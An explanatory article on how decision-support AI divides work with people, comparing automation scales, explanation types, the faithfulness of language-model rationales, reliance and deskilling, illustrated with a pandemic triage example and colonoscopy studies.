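# Human and AI Roles in Decision Support: Explanation, Automation and Human Agency

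## The parts of a supported decision

Decision support is software that informs or advises a person making a decision. Banks use it to assess loan applications, judges to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and doctors to diagnose patients and choose treatments. Many current systems learn from past cases how to assess new ones, and often even their designers cannot explain why a system produced a particular output. Much of the research therefore concerns how much of a decision a machine should make, and what a person has to know about its output to keep real control of the result.

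*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a case of medical triage that brings both questions together. Triage is the sorting of patients when there is not enough care for all of them. During a pandemic, a clinician must send each arriving patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. Beds are scarce, and patients who wait get worse. An AI system holds data on everyone in the waiting room, including age, profession, symptoms and general fitness.

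The same model could support this clinician in different ways without any change to its calculations. It could show which facts about a patient counted most but keep its answer hidden. It could give an explicit recommendation, such as "admit to intensive care". It could place the routine patients itself and pass the others to the clinician, for instance when two people need the last intensive care bed. Researchers call this deferral. Or, under supervised autonomy, it could place every patient within moments while the clinician watches, asks for explanations and adjusts the model afterwards.

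### Five separate choices

A designer of these arrangements makes at least five choices, and can make most of them independently. Numbered scales of automation instead rank the arrangements by one measure, how much the machine does.

One part of a supported decision is what the AI shows: bare data, an explanation, a recommendation, or some mixture. Another is when the AI shows it. *Humanwashing* (2026), a paper on human oversight, addresses whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human contribution. In triage, for example, the AI might show "intensive care" when the clinician opens the patient's file, or only after the clinician has entered a choice. In the second case, the clinician has already formed a judgement without seeing the suggestion.

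Another part of a supported decision is who makes it. *Humanwashing* also asks whether the system needs a positive instruction from the human. If the patient goes nowhere until the clinician confirms, the clinician decides. If the patient goes to the ward unless somebody objects within a minute, the system decides and the clinician holds a veto. Who can reverse a decision is a further choice. Van der Waa and colleagues observe that when the AI divides the patients, clinicians may feel in control because they can change the division, yet lack the time to review it properly. Human agency, the actual power to form a judgement, make the decision and change the outcome, can therefore be much smaller than the formal power.

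The last part is who answers for the result, which need not be whoever made the decision. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, distinguishes systems that assist a worker's decision, systems that act as arbiter and systems that manage the worker. An arbiter system holds the authority, but the worker has to explain its decision to the customer. The hospital equivalent is a nurse who has to tell a family why their father is being sent home, though the nurse had no part in the decision.

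A supported decision has more than these five parts. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) also covers who frames the problem, who generates the options and who challenges them. For example, someone chose the three places patients could be sent, and the number of beds in each, before the first patient arrived.

### Three kinds of guidance

Dividing what the AI shows into "advice" and "no advice" is too coarse. Silver (1991), in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*, pointed out that a decision support system may guide its users deliberately or inadvertently. For example, a waiting list sorted by the model's scores steers the clinician to the top name, whether or not anyone meant it as advice. Silver distinguished three forms of deliberate guidance, which Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger (2021) summarise in *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated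 Decision-Making*.

Informative guidance supplies relevant information without implying what to do with it. For example, a triage screen might show the patient's symptoms and fitness, the hospital's definition of "severe", and the number of free beds.

Quasi-suggestive guidance contains no explicit recommendation, but the reader can directly infer one. Suppose the screen gives the patient's estimated chance of survival as 90% in intensive care, 80% on the ward and 60% at home. Nobody has recommended anything, and the direction is still plain. (It does not settle the matter, since the same bed might do more for somebody else.)

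Suggestive guidance makes a recommendation, such as "Send this patient to intensive care", or offers a set of alternatives, such as intensive care or the ward. Parkes (2010), in *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*, notes that suggestions may concern interim judgements as well as the final choice, so a screen that reads "symptoms: probably severe" without recommending where to send the patient is also suggestive. Parkes built three versions of a program for deciding whether to liquidate a failing company: one without guidance, one with informative guidance and one with suggestive guidance. All three used the same underlying decision model. A hospital can likewise change the kind of guidance by changing what the screen shows, without changing the model.

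Support meant to be informative can easily become quasi-suggestive by accident. Schemmer and colleagues propose systems that explain their reasoning but withhold their answer. In their example, a loan officer learns that the AI's decision would change if the applicant's income rose from £30,000 to £45,000. Since a higher income rarely counts against a borrower, the officer can infer that the AI would refuse the loan.

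### Six explanations of one patient

In this field, an explanation is information about why an AI system produced an output or how far a person can trust it. Types of explanation differ in what they leave out, which is easy to see with a model simple enough to work by hand. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote such a model for their simulation. It gives 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. Doctors state in advance which groups they want to favour, and each preference adds 0.25 for a patient who fits it and subtracts 0.25 for one who does not. A total of 2.5 or more means intensive care, a total from 1.5 up to 2.5 means the ward, and anything lower means home.

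Suppose the doctors favour patients under 60 and patients who work in medicine. A 58-year-old nurse with average symptoms then scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, which is just enough for the output to be intensive care.

A feature attribution shows which inputs contributed most to the output. Here, the simplest attribution is the list of points: symptoms 2, age 0.25, profession 0.25. Models that learn from data have no such list, so methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate one. Attributions are quick to read and can expose a bias, such as a weight on profession that the hospital's guidelines forbid, but they do not explain why an input mattered.

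A contrastive explanation tells the clinician why the AI chose one option instead of another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things to each other, Miller (2017) argues that explanations always answer a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when nobody mentions Q. The event P is the fact, and the expected alternative Q is the foil. In our example, the AI chose intensive care rather than the ward because the nurse is under 60 and works in medicine. The symptoms are not part of this explanation, since average symptoms alone score 2 and lead to the ward. But the symptoms fully explain why the AI chose intensive care rather than home, because under these two preferences nobody with average symptoms can score below 1.5. The symptoms are the largest item in the attribution, yet they are irrelevant to a clinician who was hesitating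 between intensive care and the ward.

Knowing which foil the clinician has in mind is difficult. Van der Waa and colleagues think contrastive explanations are feasible when there are only two options, the contrast is always the same, or the person has time to state it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, instead propose predicting the answer a person would probably give and using it as the foil.

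A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the inputs that would change the output. Had the nurse been 60, the score would have been 2 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 2, and the output would have been the ward. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the idea for automated decisions, using the example of a loan applicant who learns what income would have secured the loan. In their definition, certain variables take new values, all the others stay constant, and the model returns a different result. They call the ideal case the "closest possible world", but add that several different counterfactuals may help more than the nearest one, partly because people can change only some facts about themselves. A counterfactual describes how the output depends on the inputs, not how the patient's body works, and a two-year difference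 in age may not affect the nurse's chances.

People often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations. According to Buçinca and colleagues, a contrastive explanation compares two outcomes, while a counterfactual explanation compares two sets of inputs. The distinction is clear when someone is choosing among three destinations. It is less clear when a bank can only grant or refuse a loan, because the reason the bank refused the loan rather than approving it is nearly the same as the change that would get it approved.

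Similar past cases are a more concrete kind of explanation. The screen might show earlier patients of about the same age and condition, where each one went and how they fared. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes using such cases in medicine to show patients with similar tests and signs, or patients whose diagnosis turned out differently. Clinicians can treat these cases as evidence in their own right. Which cases appear depends on what counts as similar, since a search that matches patients on profession will return different people from one that matches them on fitness.

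A confidence explanation describes how reliable the system is. According to van der Waa and colleagues, the minimal version gives the number of similar past situations in which the system was right, such as 17 out of 20. Reading this takes the clinician almost no time. In triage the count is open to doubt, because nobody observes how a patient on the ward would have done in intensive care.

The last part is the written rationale. A language model, an AI system that produces text, can justify an output in ordinary sentences, such as "This patient's condition could deteriorate quickly, and intensive care allows continuous monitoring." This reads like a colleague's note, but it is false as an account of the scoring rule, which contains no term for deterioration or monitoring.

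### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for this problem. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The note about deterioration is plausible but unfaithful. "The patient is a nurse" is faithful but incomplete, and many clinicians would find it a poor reason to give someone a bed. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when people act on the belief that it reflects the model's reasoning. They also argue that readers cannot detect this problem by reading the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. A clinician who approves a rationale is therefore judging its plausibility.

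The problem is especially acute for language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a model generates the explanation of its answer by the same process as the answer, without separate access to information about how it produced that answer. Developers also optimise these models for coherent and helpful text, and therefore for plausibility.

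One way to check a rationale is to delete a fact it cites and see whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gives the example of an exam question about a newborn with facial malformations and a heart defect. The model cited both, but its answer changed only when the heart defect was deleted. Across six mostly small models and 150 such questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

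That figure probably overstates the problem, because if two findings each suffice for a diagnosis, deleting either one changes nothing, even though the model may have used both. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, which makes deletion an unreliable test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers do help other models predict their behaviour, so the explanations evidently carry some information about the models' criteria. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

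*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that the counterfactuals language models write about their own outputs are usually valid but far from minimal. The change they describe would alter the output, but a much smaller one would too. The nurse might be told, "With mild symptoms, the output would have been the ward." This is true (the score would be 1.5), but it omits that two more years of age would also have changed the output to the ward.

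This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees and that we should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that decision makers treat a language model's rationale as an argument to examine. A clinician can check at the bedside whether a patient is likely to deteriorate, regardless of how the model reached its output. But to judge whether the model will handle the next patient sensibly, the clinician needs to know which information affects its output.

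### Reliance and skill

In the most common arrangement today, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the AI acts as an adviser, and a human makes the final decision. The human therefore has to tell good advice from bad. Overreliance means following wrong advice, as when the clinician accepts a recommendation to send home a patient who needs a hospital bed. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both, so a high rate of agreement with the AI isn't evidence of it unless we also know how often the AI was right.

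Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of checking carefully oneself. Some writers use the term for overreliance, the error of following bad advice, but the habit and the error can each occur without the other. A clinician who confirms every recommendation without reading it shows automation bias even if they are all correct. One who examines the patient thoroughly and is still persuaded by bad advice has overrelied without showing automation bias.

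Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine performs the task. It affects who can reverse a decision, because a clinician who no longer knows how to triage still has the right to overrule the system but has little basis for doing so. The loss can go unnoticed for as long as the machine works. Buçinca and colleagues cite an accounting case in which it became apparent that people's skills had declined only when the software was gone, after years of use.

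## Scales that run from full automation to full human agency

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviewed how people could control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance, and described ten ways of dividing this work between a person and a computer. Researchers mostly use the later wording from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). The table paraphrases that wording and applies each level to the clinician who must decide whether each patient goes to intensive care, a ward or home.

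| Level | What the computer does | In triage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clinician examines and places every patient |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen lists intensive care, ward and home |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows "intensive care or ward" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "intensive care" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The clinician confirms, and the software sends the order |
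| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it in time | The order goes out after a minute unless the clinician objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The clinician gets a message about each placement |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The clinician can look up a placement |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The software reports only the placements it selects |
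| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The clinician has no part in the placement |

At levels 1 to 4 the clinician chooses and acts, with varying amounts of help. At level 5 the computer chooses and the clinician only has to agree, and at level 6 the computer's choice takes effect unless someone stops it. The decision therefore passes from human to machine around level 5.

The steps between levels are uneven. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the clinician sees, while levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the clinician learns after the patient has gone. The numbers only rank the levels, so level 8 is not twice as automated as level 4. Sheridan later expressed some concern that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected.

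### Four stages of a task

Placing a patient involves several tasks, and a hospital can automate some and not others. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice.

Suppose one hospital's software collects every patient's pulse, blood tests and history and estimates the chance of survival in each place the patient could be sent. The clinician then chooses the place and telephones the ward. Automation is high in the first two stages and almost absent from the last two. In a second hospital, the clinician examines the patients and chooses without help, then types one word, and the software writes the order, reserves the bed and calls a porter. This hospital has automated only the last stage. A single number for each system would not show which stages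 are automated or how the system might fail. In the first hospital, a mixed-up blood test can mislead the clinician's judgement. In the second, a software fault can send a correctly assessed patient to the wrong bed.

Parasuraman and colleagues judged whether to automate a stage mainly by how automation would affect the performance of the people involved, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that Parasuraman and colleagues recommended low to moderate automation of choosing and acting when the stakes are high, because they were concerned that someone who has to take over from a failed system may not know enough about the situation to do so well.

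### Does the level affect performance?

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes on a later stage or works at a higher level within a stage. They looked at performance while the automation worked, performance after it failed, workload, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

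More automation was associated with better routine performance and, less clearly, a lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In triage, this is the step from showing survival estimates on a screen to showing "intensive care".

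Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose a more automated triage tool raises the share of correct placements from 90% to 94% when it works properly, but lowers it from 70% to 40% when it fails. If the tool fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the hospital gains 4(1 − *p*) percentage points and loses 30*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 4/34, so the more automated tool reduces correct placements overall if it fails in more than about 12% of cases. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If failures lead to more dangerous errors, such as sending home a patient who needs intensive care, the hospital should tolerate fewer failures.

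Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, argued that the evidence for the lumberjack effect is weak for complex work. They did not find the predicted trade-off when they varied the degree of automation for expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original meta-analysis, disputed this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected to the kind of automation in the simulator and to how the experiment assessed situation awareness. They also pointed out that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, which is one side of the supposed trade-off, and that it may have had too few participants to detect an effect, in which case its failure to find one is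 poor evidence that none exists.

Researchers disagree more deeply about what a scale of automation can be used for. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such general data can predict performance in a complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so researchers should build up their conclusions from observations of particular systems.

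Laboratory results also conflict. According to Irons and colleagues, automating information collection can improve situation awareness, while automating the decision reduces it. Yet *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports higher situation awareness when the computer selected the option. Perhaps people with less to decide could pay more attention to the situation.

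The meta-analysis gives a hospital good reason to look for trouble when it moves from showing estimates to recommending a place, but it doesn't show how much trouble to expect. The nuclear study also doesn't show that the move is safe in a hospital. Nuclear operators rehearse failures in simulators and work in crews, while a clinician on a night shift may do neither.

### Objections to a single line

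A single line from manual to automatic implies that more automation must mean less human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects this in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and replaces the line with two axes, one for human control and one for computer automation. A digital camera is high on both, because it sets focus and exposure by itself while the photographer sees the picture in advance and decides when to take it. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, rightly, since nobody could react in time. Playing the piano is the reverse. (Other researchers plot automation against explainability.)

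Two triage tools could perform the same calculations but give clinicians very different amounts of control. One places the patients and reports the result. The other shows the proposed placements first, lets the clinician move a patient and see who would lose a bed, and allows ten minutes to undo the change. The second tool offers more human control on Shneiderman's axes, with no less automation.

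The two axes are less independent for a single patient. If the clinician wants to send the patient to the ward and the tool has selected intensive care, only one of those choices can be followed. Good design can help the clinician understand the choice and give them more chances to intervene, but it cannot let both the clinician and the tool make the final decision.

In *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, Doshi and Moore (2025) propose a scale on which either the human or the AI may make the decision and the other may contribute. They object to the assumption that the decision belongs to the human and the machine either assists or takes over. The scale has 20 types in ten matching pairs, each with one type where a human decides and one where an AI does. The contributor may supply many options, a few or one, or it may have the power to approve the decision or to veto it. In other types it only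 learns of the decision, either every time, on request or when the decision maker sees fit. In the ninth pair the contributor never learns of the decision, and the tenth has no contributor.

The matching pairs cover ordinary arrangements that Sheridan and Verplank's list leaves out. For example, an AI may have to approve a human's decision, as when a clinician chooses the ward but the software holds the order until it confirms that a bed is free.

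Doshi and Moore classify the opposite case, human approval, as a type in which the AI decides. They describe the person who approves as involved in the decision but having no input into it. This conflicts with the test in *Humanwashing* of whether the system needs a positive instruction. By that test, a clinician whose approval is required for every order decides.

Who controls the decision may depend on what happens after the clinician refuses the tool's draft order. The clinician controls it if they then place the patient themselves. But if the tool drafts another order, the clinician could keep refusing without ever deciding where a patient goes.

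All these scales also leave out conversation. Irons and colleagues note that levels of automation are contentious partly because they omit how people and AI work together. They use a framework with three modes: automation, augmentation (the AI informs or advises and the human decides) and collaboration. In collaboration, the human and the AI exchange information, and each adapts to the other's latest contribution. Suppose a clinician tells the tool that a patient lives alone, receives a revised estimate, and then asks how the patient would do with daily nurse visits. No level from 1 to 10 describes this exchange, but it would fit a classification by interaction pattern. One such classification has seven patterns.

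### The Human Agency Scale

Most scales of automation start from the machine. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, start from the person and distinguish five levels of human involvement:

- **H1:** the AI handles the whole task alone.
- **H2:** the AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- **H3:** the human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
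- **H4:** the AI needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- **H5:** the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

They recommend automation for tasks at H1 and H2 and augmentation for the rest, and stress that a higher level is not inherently better.

Between January and May 2025 they asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations to rate tasks from their own jobs, 844 tasks in all, such as judging the risk of a loan from an applicant's financial statements. They also asked 52 AI experts what level was feasible with current systems. In 45.2% of the occupations, H3 was the level workers wanted most often. The researchers take this as a sign that people and AI could work as partners.

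The wording of the survey weakens this conclusion. It measured the level workers *desired* with a question about how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively, but people can believe that a task needs their help and wish that it didn't. When asked how much they wanted an AI to do the task completely, workers were positive about 46.1% of the tasks. The experts agreed only moderately about which level was feasible, scoring 0.511 on a standard measure of agreement where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

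The definition of H3 adds a difficulty because it includes a result as well as a division of labour. The result is complementarity, meaning that the human and AI perform better together than either does alone. If a nurse and a triage tool shared the work equally but did worse than the tool alone, they would have no obvious place on the scale.

A person can also be involved in a decision system without having agency over its decisions. For example, a nurse might enter vital signs every few minutes into a system that places all the patients. The system cannot function without the nurse, so the arrangement is at H5, but the nurse has no say in any placement.

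This distinction affects the largest application of the scale so far. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from about two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic used language models to label each conversation and gave the academic researchers only grouped results. The models placed 72% of conversations at H4 and 18.2% at H1 or H2. The share at H1 or H2 was 58.7% for making presentation slides and 4.9% for personal medical guidance.

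The researchers conclude that users mostly direct the AI and keep ownership of the work. The labels do not quite show this. H4 was named "human leads, AI assists", but it was defined as the AI requiring human input to complete the task successfully. A chatbot can hardly give medical guidance until the user describes the symptoms, so someone who answers six questions and then follows its advice exactly might count as H4, even though the chatbot in effect made the decision.

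Another reason for caution is that the researchers could not check the labels on the Claude conversations. They checked each label on ten conversations from a public collection instead, and revised the instructions until the model agreed with them on all ten. The data also exclude Anthropic's agent products, where the AI probably does more alone.

How users handled the answers is better evidence of agency. The share who accepted an answer without changes fell from 21% on the least important tasks to 13% on the most important. But the share who substantially adapted the answer also fell, from 60% on consequential tasks to 52% on high-stakes ones, while the share who only sought to understand it rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. The figures could also mean that people facing a serious decision first make sure they understand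 the advice. Transcripts usually end before users make their decisions, so they can't show which interpretation is right.

### Scales for clinical work

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, sorts medical AI into three categories by the work it does for the doctor. The categories appear in an appendix to the codes that US doctors use for billing. Assistive software detects relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions. Augmentative software analyses or measures data and produces a clinically meaningful output, which a doctor still has to interpret. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor being involved at the time.

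Software can count as "autonomous" here without acting alone. In the lowest of three grades, it offers a diagnosis or plan that the doctor can contest and must put into effect. In the middle grade, it starts the process and gives the doctor a chance to override it. In the highest, treatment goes ahead unless the doctor takes the initiative to contest it. Triage software that independently concludes that a patient needs intensive care and leaves the rest to the doctor could therefore be autonomous in the lowest grade.

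*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) draws on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At L0 the dentist does everything. At L1 the AI helps the dentist see more or save time, for example by marking features on an X-ray. At L2 it makes recommendations, which the dentist must explicitly approve. At L3 it carries out a task the dentist has started, within set limits, as when a robot guides an implant along an approved path. At L4 it plans and completes several steps on its own and refers exceptions to the dentist. L5 is still hypothetical, and would be something like a mobile clinic that diagnoses and performs simple treatments with nobody supervising in real time.

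The main change comes at L3, where the dentist authorises the goal and the AI performs the action. Shujaat writes that the risk at this level is a supervisor who could step in but doesn't.

Shujaat assigns levels to tasks instead of devices, since one product may read scans at one level and plan treatment at another. Each level applies only within a stated domain, which covers the setting, the kind of patient, the procedure and how long the action remains reversible. Reversibility also matters in triage, where staff can move a patient from the ward to intensive care if a bed is free, but a patient sent home may get worse with nobody watching. A hospital might therefore reasonably give its software more freedom to admit patients than to send them home.

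The dental framework is a proposal that has not been empirically validated. Each level combines capability, authority, oversight, domain and risk, which may not rise together, so software with modest abilities and wide authority, for example, is hard to place.

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (November 2026), Liu and Liu base their levels mainly on who may carry out an action and whether a human authorises each case. At A0 the AI supplies information, and at A1 it advises. At A2 it prepares an action that a human must confirm. At A3 it acts by itself within set bounds, and at A4 it manages care over time and adapts as it goes. Like Shujaat, they assign a level to a particular task and action in a particular workflow.

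Liu and Liu place their first boundary between A1 and A2, where the AI begins to prepare actions that are ready to execute. The advice itself may not change. If the screen shows only "intensive care", the clinician has to write an order whether or not the advice is right. Once the tool has drafted the order, the clinician can agree with one click, but disagreeing still takes work. At A2, Liu and Liu require "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" before the action goes ahead.

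The second boundary lies between A2 and A3, where the AI begins to act without anybody approving the individual case at the time. If a hospital's senior doctors approve a rule that lets software admit anyone with average symptoms to the ward, the arrangement is at A3, because nobody approves each patient's admission. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 is also at A3, because a person who misses the chance to veto an action has not authorised it.

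Liu and Liu describe some features separately from the level, including how much the AI influences the decision and how far into the future its actions reach. They also propose that hospitals record what each system may do and under what conditions, and reduce or withdraw its authority when those conditions are not met. For example, a triage tool could drop from A3 to A2 whenever it stops receiving laboratory results. Their article is a viewpoint, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would assign a system the same level and how the controls would affect workload and care.

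### One triage tool on three scales

Suppose a triage tool reads a patient's record, scores the patient, selects intensive care and drafts the admission order. The clinician sees the draft above a button marked "Approve". One click sends the order, and the software then reserves the bed and calls a porter.

This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. The level describes only the moment of choice, though the tool also gathers the information, analyzes it and performs nearly all of the action. The level would be the same whether the clinician had just spent twenty minutes with the patient or had never seen them.

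The tool could be rated H2 or H4 on the Human Agency Scale. A single click is minimal human input, which fits H2, but the tool cannot complete the admission without it, and H4 is defined as needing human input for success. H2 is the better reading because the scale concerns how much human involvement the task requires, and the click is necessary only because the hospital requires it. The scale cannot record whether a tool needs the clinician's knowledge or permission.

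The tool is at A2 on Liu and Liu's gradient if the clinician's approval is explicit, informed and specific to the case. The click is explicit, and it is specific to the case if the clinician approves patients one at a time rather than with an "Approve all" button. Whether it is informed depends on what the clinician has read and had time to consider, so inspecting the software is not enough to classify the tool. This is the most useful of the three classifications, but the label A2 does not indicate how strongly the draft influenced the clinician.

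The tool is just as hard to place on the other scales. Doshi and Moore would say the AI holds the decision. Under the dental framework, the tool seems to be L2 up to the click and possibly L3 after it, because Shujaat classifies software that automatically sends an approved surgical plan for fabrication as L3.

### Whether approval amounts to agency

The "Approve" button gives the clinician formal power over every order. To have agency, the clinician must also be able to form a judgement, which requires information from outside the draft. Doshi and Moore distinguish between checking an output and checking the process behind it. A triage order is hard to check as an output because the clinician cannot yet know how the patient will do. The clinician has to examine either the patient or the tool's reasons, and both take time and skill. Doshi and Moore add that people need prior knowledge of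 a task to audit it, and that using AI as a substitute for their own effort makes that knowledge harder to acquire.

The alternatives to approval also matter. If refusing an order means filling in a long form while other patients wait, the clinician has a reason to approve doubtful drafts, but may still have to answer for them. Irons and colleagues cite the principle that people should have control over the decisions others hold them responsible for, especially when the stakes are high.

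A hospital cannot tell whether clinicians are exercising agency by counting their approvals. Suppose an AI tool drafts 100 orders, 5 of them wrong, and two clinicians each approve 95. The first rejects the 5 wrong orders. The second rejects 5 at random, which catches an average of one wrong order in every four such batches (5 × 5/100 = 0.25 per batch). Both clinicians have the same approval rate and change five outcomes, but only the first uses judgement to decide which orders to reject.

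A better test is for a hospital to run a simulation in which comparable clinicians get the same patients but different drafts, some of them plainly wrong. If a patient who clearly needs intensive care goes home whenever the draft recommends it, the tool is making the decision, even though a clinician has approved every order. Clinicians are exercising their own judgement if they send that patient to intensive care whatever the draft recommends. The test needs clear cases because a sensible clinician may follow either draft when two placements are equally defensible.

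## Explanations without a recommendation

If a draft order can in effect make a clinician's decision, one remedy is to show the clinician the AI's reasons but not its answer. Schemmer and colleagues call this Intelligent Decision Assistance, defined as an AI that supports humans and explains its reasoning but does not recommend explicit decisions or actions. In triage, the model would still determine where each patient should go, but the clinician would see only which facts most affected its output, what happened to similar patients, or which change in the patient's details would change the output.

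Schemmer and colleagues place this idea on a plot of how much a system explains against how much of the decision it leaves to the person. Full automation offers almost no explanation and little human autonomy. Traditional decision support adds explanations but usually comes with a recommendation. Intelligent Decision Assistance combines high explainability with full human autonomy. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish it from tools that only collect or analyse information, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's free beds, because its explanations concern the decision itself.

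Schemmer and colleagues predict that people will engage more with the task, perform better than people working without AI, and suffer less from the harms of automation, especially deskilling. They do not predict better performance than a recommendation would give, and they accept that full automation will probably perform better where the AI is far better than the person.

### The argument for withholding the answer

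The argument starts from the claim that a recommendation already automates part of a decision, even when the person can ignore it. Schemmer and colleagues cite work by Parkes in which explicit suggestions could lead to automation bias, while informative guidance did not.

Schemmer and colleagues then argue that people who accept answers instead of checking them become less engaged with the work, which leads to deskilling in the long run. This matters most in expert work, because experts label the data that the AI learns from, challenge its errors and work out what to do when conditions change. They give the example of an investment firm whose brokers have come to depend on software. New regulations make the software obsolete, and the firm no longer has the expertise to build a replacement, while brokers at a rival firm have stayed in practice.

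The remaining premise is that explanations help even without a recommendation. If the recommendation causes the harm and much of the benefit comes from the explanation, a designer can drop the recommendation and keep the explanation. The argument fails if AI help does not erode skill, if explanations are of little use alone, or if nobody can give the explanation without giving the answer.

### Does AI help erode skill?

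The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

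Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

On days with AI in the same period, the rate was 25.3%, no higher than before doctors had the system. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this may affect how we read earlier trials. If using AI makes doctors less effective without it, a trial that compares days with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

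The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more hurried, but the study had no data on how long each inspection took. The detection rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest, so some of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

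It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". But three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Such a lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

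A Norwegian follow-up supports this interpretation, though not strongly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which after adjustment was not significantly different from their rate before AI.

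Pedersen and colleagues found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. They note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the harm may be temporary.

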